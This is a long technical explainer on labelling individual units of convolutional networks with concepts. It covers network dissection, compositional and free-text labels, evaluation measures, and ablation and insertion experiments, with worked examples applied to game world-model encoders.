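If a layer has no activation function, the network could mix its units using any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, so nothing in the layer itself singles out one set of directions. For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the next layer's weights can undo only reordering the units, multiplying each unit by its own positive number, and combinations of the two, none of which mixes units together.

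A two-unit example shows why a rotation fails. Suppose that before ReLU, the units have the values (1, −1) at one position and (1, 0) at another. ReLU turns both pairs into (1, 0). But if we apply the 45-degree rotation first, the pairs become (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and ReLU leaves them unchanged. No matrix *B* can turn (1, 0) into both of these results. Bau and colleagues could undo their rotation because they applied it to the layer's finished output.

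The theory predicts that units should have no advantage in a layer without an activation function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by running network dissection on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects:

- In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers, rotation reduced the number of units that matched concepts.
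- In a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, rotation made no difference.
- In a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number.

Before any rotation, the two networks without the activation function also had far fewer units that matched concepts. This is stronger evidence than the theorem alone, which shows only that ReLU makes the unit directions distinctive, not that training will put recognisable concepts there. Godfrey and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out other influences on training, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

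The activation function therefore matters when choosing which outputs of a world-model encoder to label. The car-racing encoder applies ReLU after each convolution, so its units should be reasonable candidates. DreamerV3 uses SiLU, which isn't among the six functions that Godfrey and colleagues list, but SiLU is almost identical to ReLU for large positive and negative values, so it can't allow any mixing that ReLU rules out. At a point with no activation function, the units may be no better than random mixtures, and the rotation test would be worth repeating.

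Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that this rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its directions during training. This explanation is a guess, and it isn't obviously right, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately without mixing them.

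### Networks trained without labels

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from classifiers trained on human-labelled images, whereas world models usually learn from unlabelled frames. Self-supervised networks are a closer comparison because their training targets also come from the data. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 of them, all but one of which used AlexNet or a close variant. Several learned from video or from a moving camera, on tasks such as predicting the camera's movement (egomotion), tracking patches through a video, and putting frames in order.

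None of the 12 came close to the supervised networks in number of unique detectors. The titles of the results pages on MIT CSAIL's project site give the number of units, out of 256, that match a concept with IoU ≥ 0.04, and the number of concepts they cover. The egomotion network has 37 such units covering 13 concepts. A network trained on a related task called "learning by moving" has 60 covering 16 concepts, and one that predicts the sound accompanying a video frame has 48 covering 21. A supervised AlexNet trained on Places205 for 2.4 million steps has 99 covering 61.

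| Training task | Detectors among 256 units | Different concepts | Labels for objects and their parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 99 | 61 | Many, including tree, road, car and mountain |
| Egomotion | 37 | 13 | Sky |
| Learning by moving | 60 | 16 | Sky, grass, sea, road |
| Sound prediction | 48 | 21 | Car, tree, grass, sea, mountain, head, hair |

Most detectors in the self-supervised networks match textures. At least nine of the egomotion network's 37 detectors have the label "veined", and its only object label is "sky", with scores of 0.04 and 0.05. If a world-model encoder behaved like this, network dissection would find very few of the things an agent needs to know about.

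Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received coloured input. Textures may be enough for tracking patches, but distinguishing people and cars is more useful for predicting sound, and the network trained to predict sound did develop some units for them. On this view, a game's world model might develop units for the ball and the paddle if they strongly affect its training loss, but probably not for a small object that hardly affects it.

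The training task may not explain the whole gap. When Zhou and colleagues used features from each network to classify images from other collections, the supervised networks did much better, so the self-supervised ones may have had fewer detectors partly because they had learned less. Broden also contains no concepts for movement or distance, which a network trained on egomotion might well represent. Finally, these results are from 2017 and used old architectures. Self-supervised training has improved a lot since then, so the ranking may not hold for current methods.

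None of these tasks is quite what a world model does, either. The closest example in the 2017 paper is a video-generating network by Vondrick and colleagues, which was trained without labels and had a unit that detected people. It shows that an object detector can emerge from training on video, but we can't infer from one selected unit how common such units are.

### Low scores and unmatched concepts

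The most direct criticism of the labels comes from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must take away or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition, and he thinks the results are poor even there:

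- The best units shown in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 0.3.
- The cutoff of 0.04 is very low and unexplained.
- Even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.
- Up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", so no single unit seems to represent it.

Some of these IoU scores look worse than they are because IoU is a strict measure. If two regions have the same area and an IoU of 0.3, each shares 46% of its pixels with the other. MIT CSAIL (2017) lists a DenseNet unit with an IoU of 0.327, but this example barely changes the overall assessment.

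The activation threshold also puts a ceiling on the score. If a unit is active on a total area *m* and a concept covers a total area *c*, then even the best possible overlap gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(m, c)}{\max(m, c)}$$

Each unit is active on about 0.5% of Broden, an area equal to about 317 whole images. The average object appears in 491 images. If it fills a fifth of each, its total area equals 98 whole images. Even a perfect detector for this object would then score only 98/317, or 0.31, because the 0.5% rule makes it active on pixels that don't show the object. A score of 0.3 may therefore be close to the best a unit could get, although the ceiling is higher if some of the active pixels are in images that the score leaves out, such as those without any object labels.

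The same arithmetic helps explain the unmatched concepts. By this estimate, a concept that covers less than the area of 13 whole images can't reach the 0.04 cutoff, and Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images. There is also no reason to expect a scene classifier to have a unit for every concept in Broden. Missing matches are evidence against the claim that the network stores all human concepts in single units, but not against the labels that the method does assign. Freiesleben's remark about the small fraction of units applies to ResNet in particular, whereas 39% of the conv5 units in the supervised AlexNet above pass the cutoff.

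This reply is weaker for units near the cutoff, where most of a unit's active pixels can lie outside the concept. The human ratings are weak evidence that the cutoff isn't far too lenient. In conv5, raters accepted labels for about 138 of 194 units (71%), but only about 100 of the layer's 256 units pass the cutoff in the versions of this network on the project site. Raters therefore probably accepted many labels that scored below the cutoff of 0.04. But they judged only the top patches, where a label is most likely to fit.

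The labels describe the units poorly over a wider range of images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had identified as object detectors. They found that the units often failed to respond when the object was present (a low hit rate) and often responded when it was absent (a high false-alarm rate). Most of these units are therefore not detectors in the sense of being able to tell whether an image contains, say, a horse.

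Zhou and colleagues observe that units with the same object label can respond to different visual appearances, so the 37 airplane units might differ in the viewpoint, size or part they respond to. "Airplane" would then be a fair but imprecise label for each of them. The network's representation of airplanes would also be spread over many units, which would support Freiesleben's main point. On their project page, Bau and colleagues call the evidence from interpretable units "just a hint" that networks may not be completely opaque.

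A correct label may describe only a unit's strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of activations that count as active and checked which concept scored best for each unit. At 0.5%, one unit best matched paintings and another best matched horses. When many more activations counted, both units best matched the colour brown.

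## Labels made of several concepts or free text

The basic method gives each unit one concept from a fixed list and tests it against only the unit's strongest activations. Later methods relax each of these limits. The labels become richer, but a label can also score well more easily without describing the unit any better.

### Formulas instead of single concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled each unit with a logical formula instead of a single concept. The formula joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit in a scene classifier got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Like a single concept, a formula picks out a set of pixels, so we can calculate its IoU with the unit's mask in the same way.

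Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which can form about 12 billion three-concept formulas. They therefore used beam search, building formulas one concept at a time and keeping only the ten best at each step.

The game unit from earlier, with the label "enemy", shows how this works. Suppose the frames also contain hearts, all of them red, and that the unit's active pixels are distributed as follows:

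| Region | Pixels | Pixels where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| Red enemies | 16,384 | 12,288 |
| Other enemies | 24,576 | 0 |
| Hearts | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Other red things | 57,344 | 0 |
| Everything else | 3,989,504 | 4,096 |

With only the concepts "enemy", "red" and "heart", a search that keeps the best two formulas runs like this:

1. "Enemy" scores 0.25 and "red" 0.19, as before, and "heart" scores 0.17. The search keeps "enemy" and "red".
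2. It joins each of these to every other concept with each operator. The best results are "enemy AND red", with 0.50, and "enemy OR heart", with 0.31.
3. It extends both formulas again. "(Enemy AND red) OR heart" scores 0.57, and so does "(enemy OR heart) AND red".

The search shows that the unit is inactive on enemies that aren't red, which the one-word label didn't show. It can't distinguish between the two final formulas because they cover exactly the same pixels when every heart is red, although they predict different responses to a blue heart.

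Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. The basic method labelled one unit "bullring". Its ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, and raises the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

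They also inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. These are mixed, or polysemantic, units. The other 88 units had formulas that made sense as a whole, although this wasn't always obvious from the words. For example, the images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all show vertical rails, for which the labelled image set has no concept. A gap in the vocabulary can thus make a unit that responds to a single pattern look mixed. The game unit may be such a case, since red enemies and hearts could both match "small red shape".

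### Do longer formulas explain more?

Raising the limit on formula length can never lower the best possible IoU, because every shorter formula remains a candidate. A higher IoU therefore doesn't by itself show that a longer formula describes the unit better. The evidence would be stronger if the formula kept its advantage on images not used in the search. For a game, new frames for this test are easy to generate.

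Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a measure that doesn't reward length automatically. For a unit *k* and a label *E*, it is

$$\mathrm{DetAcc}_{k,E} = \frac{\text{images containing } E \text{ in which the unit is active on part of } E}{\text{images containing } E}$$

Adding "OR heart" to a formula makes it include every frame with hearts, which lowers the score if the unit responds to hearts less consistently than to the rest of the formula. Makinwa and colleagues compared single concepts with three-concept formulas. IoU was higher for the formula for nearly every unit in four networks, but Detection Accuracy was higher for the single concept for 56% of the units in ResNet-18 and 38% in AlexNet. On average, Detection Accuracy fell and IoU rose as formulas grew from one concept to ten.

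This suggests that much of the gain in IoU comes from adding concepts to which the unit responds only now and then. But Detection Accuracy has its own bias. An overlap of one pixel counts as a detection, so large concepts are easier to detect than small ones. It also ignores any activity outside the label. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to pick the best formula at each step, 438 of 512 units ended up with a single concept, and the scores were less closely related to the classifier's accuracy. It worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts. (A later paper uses the same name for a measure that counts pixels instead of images, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

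Beam search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, up to a set length. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach, and discards the partial formula if another formula is guaranteed to score higher than that limit. On Broden, where concepts often overlap, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in IoU was small, however. For the affected ResNet-18 units, the best formulas raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

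Some clauses have no evidence behind them, which is more worrying. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to imply that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the set shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the set can't test this. The new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, where images can test it. The two formulas for the game unit have the same problem, which a researcher could resolve by drawing a few blue hearts and testing the unit on them.

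Mu and Andreas did a test of this kind with photographs. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes to the prediction "swimming hole", so they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue. The prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. They also pasted an igloo into a corridor because a unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to igloos. The prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room", though only in the network they had dissected. These hand-picked successes show that some formulas capture more than chance overlaps with the labelled images, but not how often formulas make correct predictions.

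### Labels for weaker activations

A formula still describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also label weaker activations. They use k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. The mask for each range contains the pixels whose activation lies between the range's lower limit $\tau_1$ and upper limit $\tau_2$. A separate search then finds the best three-concept formula for each range.

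The table gives their averages for the last layer of a ResNet-18. A range is "unspecialised" if it gets one of a few very general labels that recur across units, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations have the highest scores and the least informative labels. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got these general labels for every range, so the search seems to return them when there is no learned concept to find. Area alone could produce the high scores. On average, 54% of the pixels active in the weakest range lie inside the label's mask, and they cover 34% of the mask. A mask covering 54% of all pixels and an unrelated active region covering 34% would give the same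 percentages and an IoU of about 0.26. A score for one range is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score from an untrained copy of the same encoder.

The middle ranges are more informative. For some units, weaker activations match general concepts such as "building" and stronger ones match more specific objects. One unit responds to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as activation increases. Another matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Counting weaker activations as well as strong ones, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be mixed, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among strong activations. Both figures depend on personal judgement about which concepts are related, and La Rosa and colleagues describe theirs as only indicative.

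La Rosa and colleagues also observe that weaker activations often surround the object that the stronger ones mark. Enlarging the activation map by interpolation might explain part of this. If one cell has the value 2 and the next has the value 6, some of the pixels between them get values from 3 to 5. An activation range of 3 to 5 would then include those pixels, although neither cell is in that range. The border formed by these pixels could be as large as the object itself when the object is small, as in a game frame.

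The activation function also matters. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, values near zero fell in the middle range of the five, and 95% of these middle ranges were unspecialised. A SiLU encoder like DreamerV3's rarely outputs exactly zero, so k-means would also cluster all the inactive positions, which might take up one or more of the ranges.

### Free-text labels

Formulas still depend on a fixed list of concepts with marked pixels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid marked images by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar lists of numbers. Their method has three steps:

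1. CLIP compares every image in a collection with every entry in a list of words, which gives a table of scores. The words can come from any source. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used 20,000 common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each image, the method records the mean of the unit's activation map.
3. The method chooses the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's pattern of activity across the images.

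The third step needs a measure of similarity, and the simplest choice, cosine similarity, worked badly. Oikarinen and Weng use a measure called SoftWPMI. For a word *t* and a unit *k*, it is

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + q_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives to the word $t$ for image $x$, and $q_k(x)$ is the weight of that image. The weight falls from 0.998 for the unit's most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. An image with zero weight adds log 1 = 0, and one with a weight near 1 adds roughly $\log p(t \mid x)$. The last term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units, since they do little to distinguish this unit from the others.

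Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on units in the final layers of classifiers, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. For 267 kinds of scene, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name 58% of the time and network dissection 44%. CLIP-Dissect can also name things that none of the images show. It correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed units using a collection that contained no dogs. However, training makes a final-layer unit respond to one class, so hidden units are probably harder to label. Oikarinen and Weng also rated the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and judged about two thirds to be a good match.

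The method discards information about position. Suppose a second-layer unit in the car-racing encoder has the value 10 at one of its 196 positions and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 0.05 whichever position is active. If the unit responds to a ball that appears in every frame, the mean hardly varies, and neither does CLIP's score for "ball", so the method has almost no variation to match. Pixel overlap would still work, because the ball covers only a small part of each frame.

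MILAN, by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, keeps some of this information. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where activation is in the top 1%. A captioning model then proposes up to 50 descriptions of what the regions have in common. Hernandez and colleagues trained it on 60,000 descriptions that people had written for about 20,000 units. A second model estimates how common each description is for units in general, and MILAN chooses the description *d* with the highest value of

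$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

where *E* is the set of marked regions. Suppose "red things" has probability 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "red enemies facing left" has 0.06 and 0.0005. The scores are −1.70 and −1.29, so the more specific description wins although the captioning model considers it less likely.

On four classifiers that the captioning model had not seen, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than network dissection's labels were. On a measure of text similarity, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. But the captioning model can make errors, such as describing a unit for brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and one for crowds as "athletes", apparently because it described the surroundings instead of the marked region. Pixel overlap lets a researcher count the active pixels that a label fails to cover, but MILAN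 provides no such count.

Both papers tested only networks trained on photographs, so their results are weak evidence about game frames. CLIP may not recognise a 12-pixel enemy, and MILAN's captioning model learned from descriptions of photographs. A researcher with access to the game's code could check CLIP first by testing whether its scores for "enemy" are higher on frames that contain one. With exact masks available, free text would be less useful than it is for photographs. It would be most useful for suggesting concepts to add to the list.

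### Judging competing labels

A free-text label needs a different kind of test, since there may be no images marked with "red enemies facing left". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use an image generator to make pictures from the label. They run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, average each activation map, and compare the two sets of averages. One score, the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control picture. The other is the mean activation difference:

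$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean for generated pictures} - \text{mean for controls}}{\text{standard deviation for controls}}$$

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on final-layer units with known classes. In ResNet-18, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 and a random one had 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. The scores therefore separate correct labels from random ones, but competing labels usually differ much less.

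*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into a common framework and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test removes some of a concept's correct labels, and the Extra Labels Test adds false ones. Either change makes the concept a worse match for the unit, so the score from a sound measure should fall.

Suppose an enemy appears in 100 of 1,000 frames and a unit is active in exactly those 100. The table shows what happens if we either delete half the "enemy" labels at random or add "enemy" labels to 100 random frames without an enemy. The table counts whole frames, not pixels.

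| Measure | Correct labels | Half deleted | 100 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled frames where the unit is active | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of active frames with the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row is a simple form of Detection Accuracy, which doesn't fall when labels are missing. It would therefore give a perfect score to the label "enemy" for a unit that responded just as strongly to hearts. The second row has the opposite weakness and would give a high score to a label that was far too broad. Network dissection's human ratings, which are based on top images, have the same weakness as the second row. AUC hardly changes when half the labels are removed, since most of the unlabelled frames are still inactive.

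*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that AUC and mean activation difference, the two scores CoSy uses, fail the checks and can't be relied on alone. The same is true of tests limited to highly activating images. IoU falls sharply in both checks, so this basic score has an advantage over several of its successors when the labels being compared are equally long. Anyone with exact masks for a game can run the same two checks on a new measure before using it to choose between labels.

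## Testing a label by changing the unit's output

All these measures compare a label with a unit's activity, which depends only on the image and the layers up to that unit. In a classifier or an encoder, randomizing the weights of every later layer wouldn't change the unit's IoU. So even a high IoU can't show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

The later layers may ignore the unit, as in the "road edge" example, or use it for something other than what its label describes. The game unit labelled "enemy" responds to hearts and red enemies, so a later unit could subtract a cleaner enemy signal from it and use the remainder to locate hearts. A researcher has to change the unit's output to find out how later layers use it, as Freiesleben's second condition requires.

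### Forcing units off and on in an image generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test on networks that generate pictures of rooms and churches. If some of a generator's units help draw trees, switching them off should leave fewer trees in its pictures.

Write *r* for the activation maps of one layer and *f* for the later layers, which turn *r* into a picture. Bau and colleagues choose a set of units *U*, change only those units' maps, and generate two new pictures:

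$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

The first change is an ablation, which sets the chosen units to zero. The second is an insertion, which forces each of them to a constant *k*. They set *k* to the unit's average activation at positions where the generator draws the concept. A segmentation network then marks the concept in both pictures, and the average causal effect (ACE) of the units on concept *c* is

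$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ is 1 at pixels that show the concept and 0 elsewhere, and the averages run over many random pictures and positions. Suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels in ordinary pictures, 4% after ablation and 16% after insertion. The effect is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Bau and colleagues divide by the concept's usual share so that they can compare rare concepts with common ones, which gives 1.2 here.

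The ablation and insertion results are worth reporting separately, because different pairs of results can give the same effect. If ablation left the trees at 10% and insertion raised them to 22%, the effect would also be 1.2. The units could then add trees, but the generator would still draw its usual ones without them.

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several units, so they had to choose which set of units to change. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of 20, too many to try. They instead give each unit *u* a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha_u = 0.3$, ablation removes 30% of the unit's output, and insertion moves the output 30% of the way to *k*. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to maximise the causal effect, minus a penalty for large values. Each $\alpha_u$ starts proportional to the unit's IoU, and after the search they keep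 the 20 units with the largest values.

The final ranking can differ from the IoU ranking because a unit's causal effect also depends on the later layers. A unit that marks trees perfectly has little effect if those layers multiply its output by 0.01, and a less accurate unit with a larger weight can have a larger effect. The units with the highest IoU may also duplicate one another. If they all contribute to leaves, removing them could still leave the trunks standing, so adding a lower-scoring trunk unit to the set would be better than adding another leaf unit.

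IoU is still a useful guide to which units to try. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units*, Bau and colleagues chose units in a church generator solely by their IoU with trees. Removing the 20 highest-scoring units reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

### Which objects disappear

The results also varied between objects. In a generator of conference-room images, Bau and colleagues ablated a different set of 20 of the 512 units for each of five kinds of object. Ablating the sets for people, curtains and windows removed most of those objects. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared when their sets were ablated.

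Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it, such as chairs in conference rooms or windows in bedrooms. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. But ablating at most 20 units could produce the same pattern if common objects use more units. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave most of those units active. Repeating the test with larger sets of units would help distinguish the two explanations.

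Insertion also depended on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues forced on 20 door units at one position in the activation maps of church pictures. On a building, this could produce a door that matched the wall in size, material and style, and it worked especially well where there was already a window. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. They traced the change through the later layers, where it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The label "door" therefore describes these units incompletely, because their effect depends on what other units represent nearby.

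The same method can find units that spoil the picture. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws, or "artifacts". They then ablated these units and compared the resulting pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of two sets of images differ, so a lower score is better. Raters also compared each altered picture with its original.

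| | FID | Altered picture judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are an important control, because they show that the improvement depends on which 20 units are ablated. However, Bau and colleagues measured FID on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the artifact units, so the figures don't give the improvement for an average picture. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), their abstract for a talk on the same work, gives different values (52.87, 32.11 and 52.27) with the same pattern.

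### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues tested ablations in a VGG-16 scene classifier by measuring how well it could still recognise each of 365 kinds of scene, since a classifier doesn't produce an image in which to count tree pixels. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they set only that unit to zero. They ranked the units using training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on other images without retraining it.

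The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the accuracy at choosing the right scene out of 365.

| Change to the layer | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important units removed | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important units removed | 53.5% | 52.6% |
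| All but those 20 removed | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced the accuracy for that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

The damage also extended to other scenes. The test set has 36,500 images, 100 per scene, so a fall of 0.7 points in overall accuracy means about 256 fewer correct classifications. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so more than 150 must come from other scenes.

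The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels fit the units' effect well, but Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. Labels for many other objects in a picture of a ski resort would also be easy to explain. Using the labels to predict the effect would give stronger evidence, and an earlier experiment had already tried this.

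### Are selective units more important?

That experiment was a response to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018). In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They averaged each unit's activation map and measured its class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

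where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activity for the unit's favourite class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is the mean for all other classes. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on the whole test set increased.

Selective units were no more important than less selective ones by this measure. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428. The more selective units in that network tended to matter less, mostly in the early layers. Batch normalisation also made units less selective while making the networks more robust to ablation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its highly selective units may be misleading.

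Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the effect on the whole test set is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet scene classifier. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

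Averaging over scenes can even reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose that removing unit A lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on one of 365 scenes and has no effect on the others, while removing unit B lowers it by one point on every scene. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by one point without B, so B looks about seven times as important, even though removing A does far more damage on one scene.

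The two sets of measurements therefore hardly conflict. Zhou and colleagues confirm that selectivity is a poor predictor of overall damage but find that it predicts damage to the worst-affected class fairly well. A unit's best IoU also predicts that damage, though less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units matching a concept contribute to many classes, as a bed unit might contribute to bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms. Morcos and colleagues say they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as objects, so their results don't directly concern labels like "bed".

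The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will often be sizeable by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random mixtures of units. Ablating a mixture damaged its worst-affected class less than ablating a single unit did. They also tested whether a unit's concept scores predict which class suffers most, by training a simple model on the IoU scores of units from three AlexNets and testing it on units from two others. The model predicted the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of units. This is the best evidence here that labels contain information about how the network uses a unit, although the model had to learn from ablation results which concepts matter to which scenes.

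Average error could be misleading for a world model in the same way. A ball that covers 12 pixels takes up only 0.3% of a 64×64 frame, so an ablation that removed it from every prediction might barely change the average error. An experiment on a "ball" unit should therefore measure how the ball itself changes in the predictions.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by adding a penalty for class selectivity to the training objective. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. So a network can learn the task without such units, but a network that has them may still rely on them.

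### Unusual values

An ablation shows what a unit normally does only if the rest of the network responds normally to the change. For a ReLU unit, zero is often a good replacement because the unit outputs zero when it is inactive. Suppose a unit outputs 10 at the 5% of positions that show an enemy and zero elsewhere. Setting it to zero gives the next layer the value it normally receives where there is no enemy. Replacing its output with the mean puts 0.5 at every position, a value this unit never produces. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that replacing units with their mean did more damage than replacing them with zero.

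Zero is a less suitable replacement value when the unit doesn't usually output it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero lies outside the natural range of neurons in language models, so ablation can reduce performance for reasons unrelated to a neuron's function. It instead replaces each activation with the same neuron's activation from another run. Another option, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is to search for the constant that does the least damage, so that any remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant.

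Setting a unit to a value it normally takes can still produce a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both occur, but copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Some such changes are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that are normally unused, and can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Interventions along a direction found by a linear probe carry the same risk.

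The insertion test can't show why no doors appear when the door units are forced on in the sky. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned where doors belong. The later layers might instead just respond weakly to a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The constants that force the door units on are typical values for places with doors, and the generator may never have produced them together with the activations for sky.

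### Units that do the same job

An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. Suppose units *b* and *c* both output 1 on enemies and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer computes

$$\max(0,\, b + c) - \max(0,\, b + c - 1)$$

On an enemy this gives 2 − 1 = 1. Setting either *b* or *c* to zero gives 1 − 0 = 1, and only setting both to zero reduces the result to 0. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the network depends on the pair. The network doesn't have to adapt to the loss of one unit, because it already had a second copy.

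Leavitt and Morcos suspect that this kind of redundancy explains some of the disagreement about selective units. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who also found that selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. When Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively, however, they found signs that selectivity was beneficial. The generators also show hints of redundancy. Bau and colleagues found a unit in a kitchen generator whose peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would have a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw them too.

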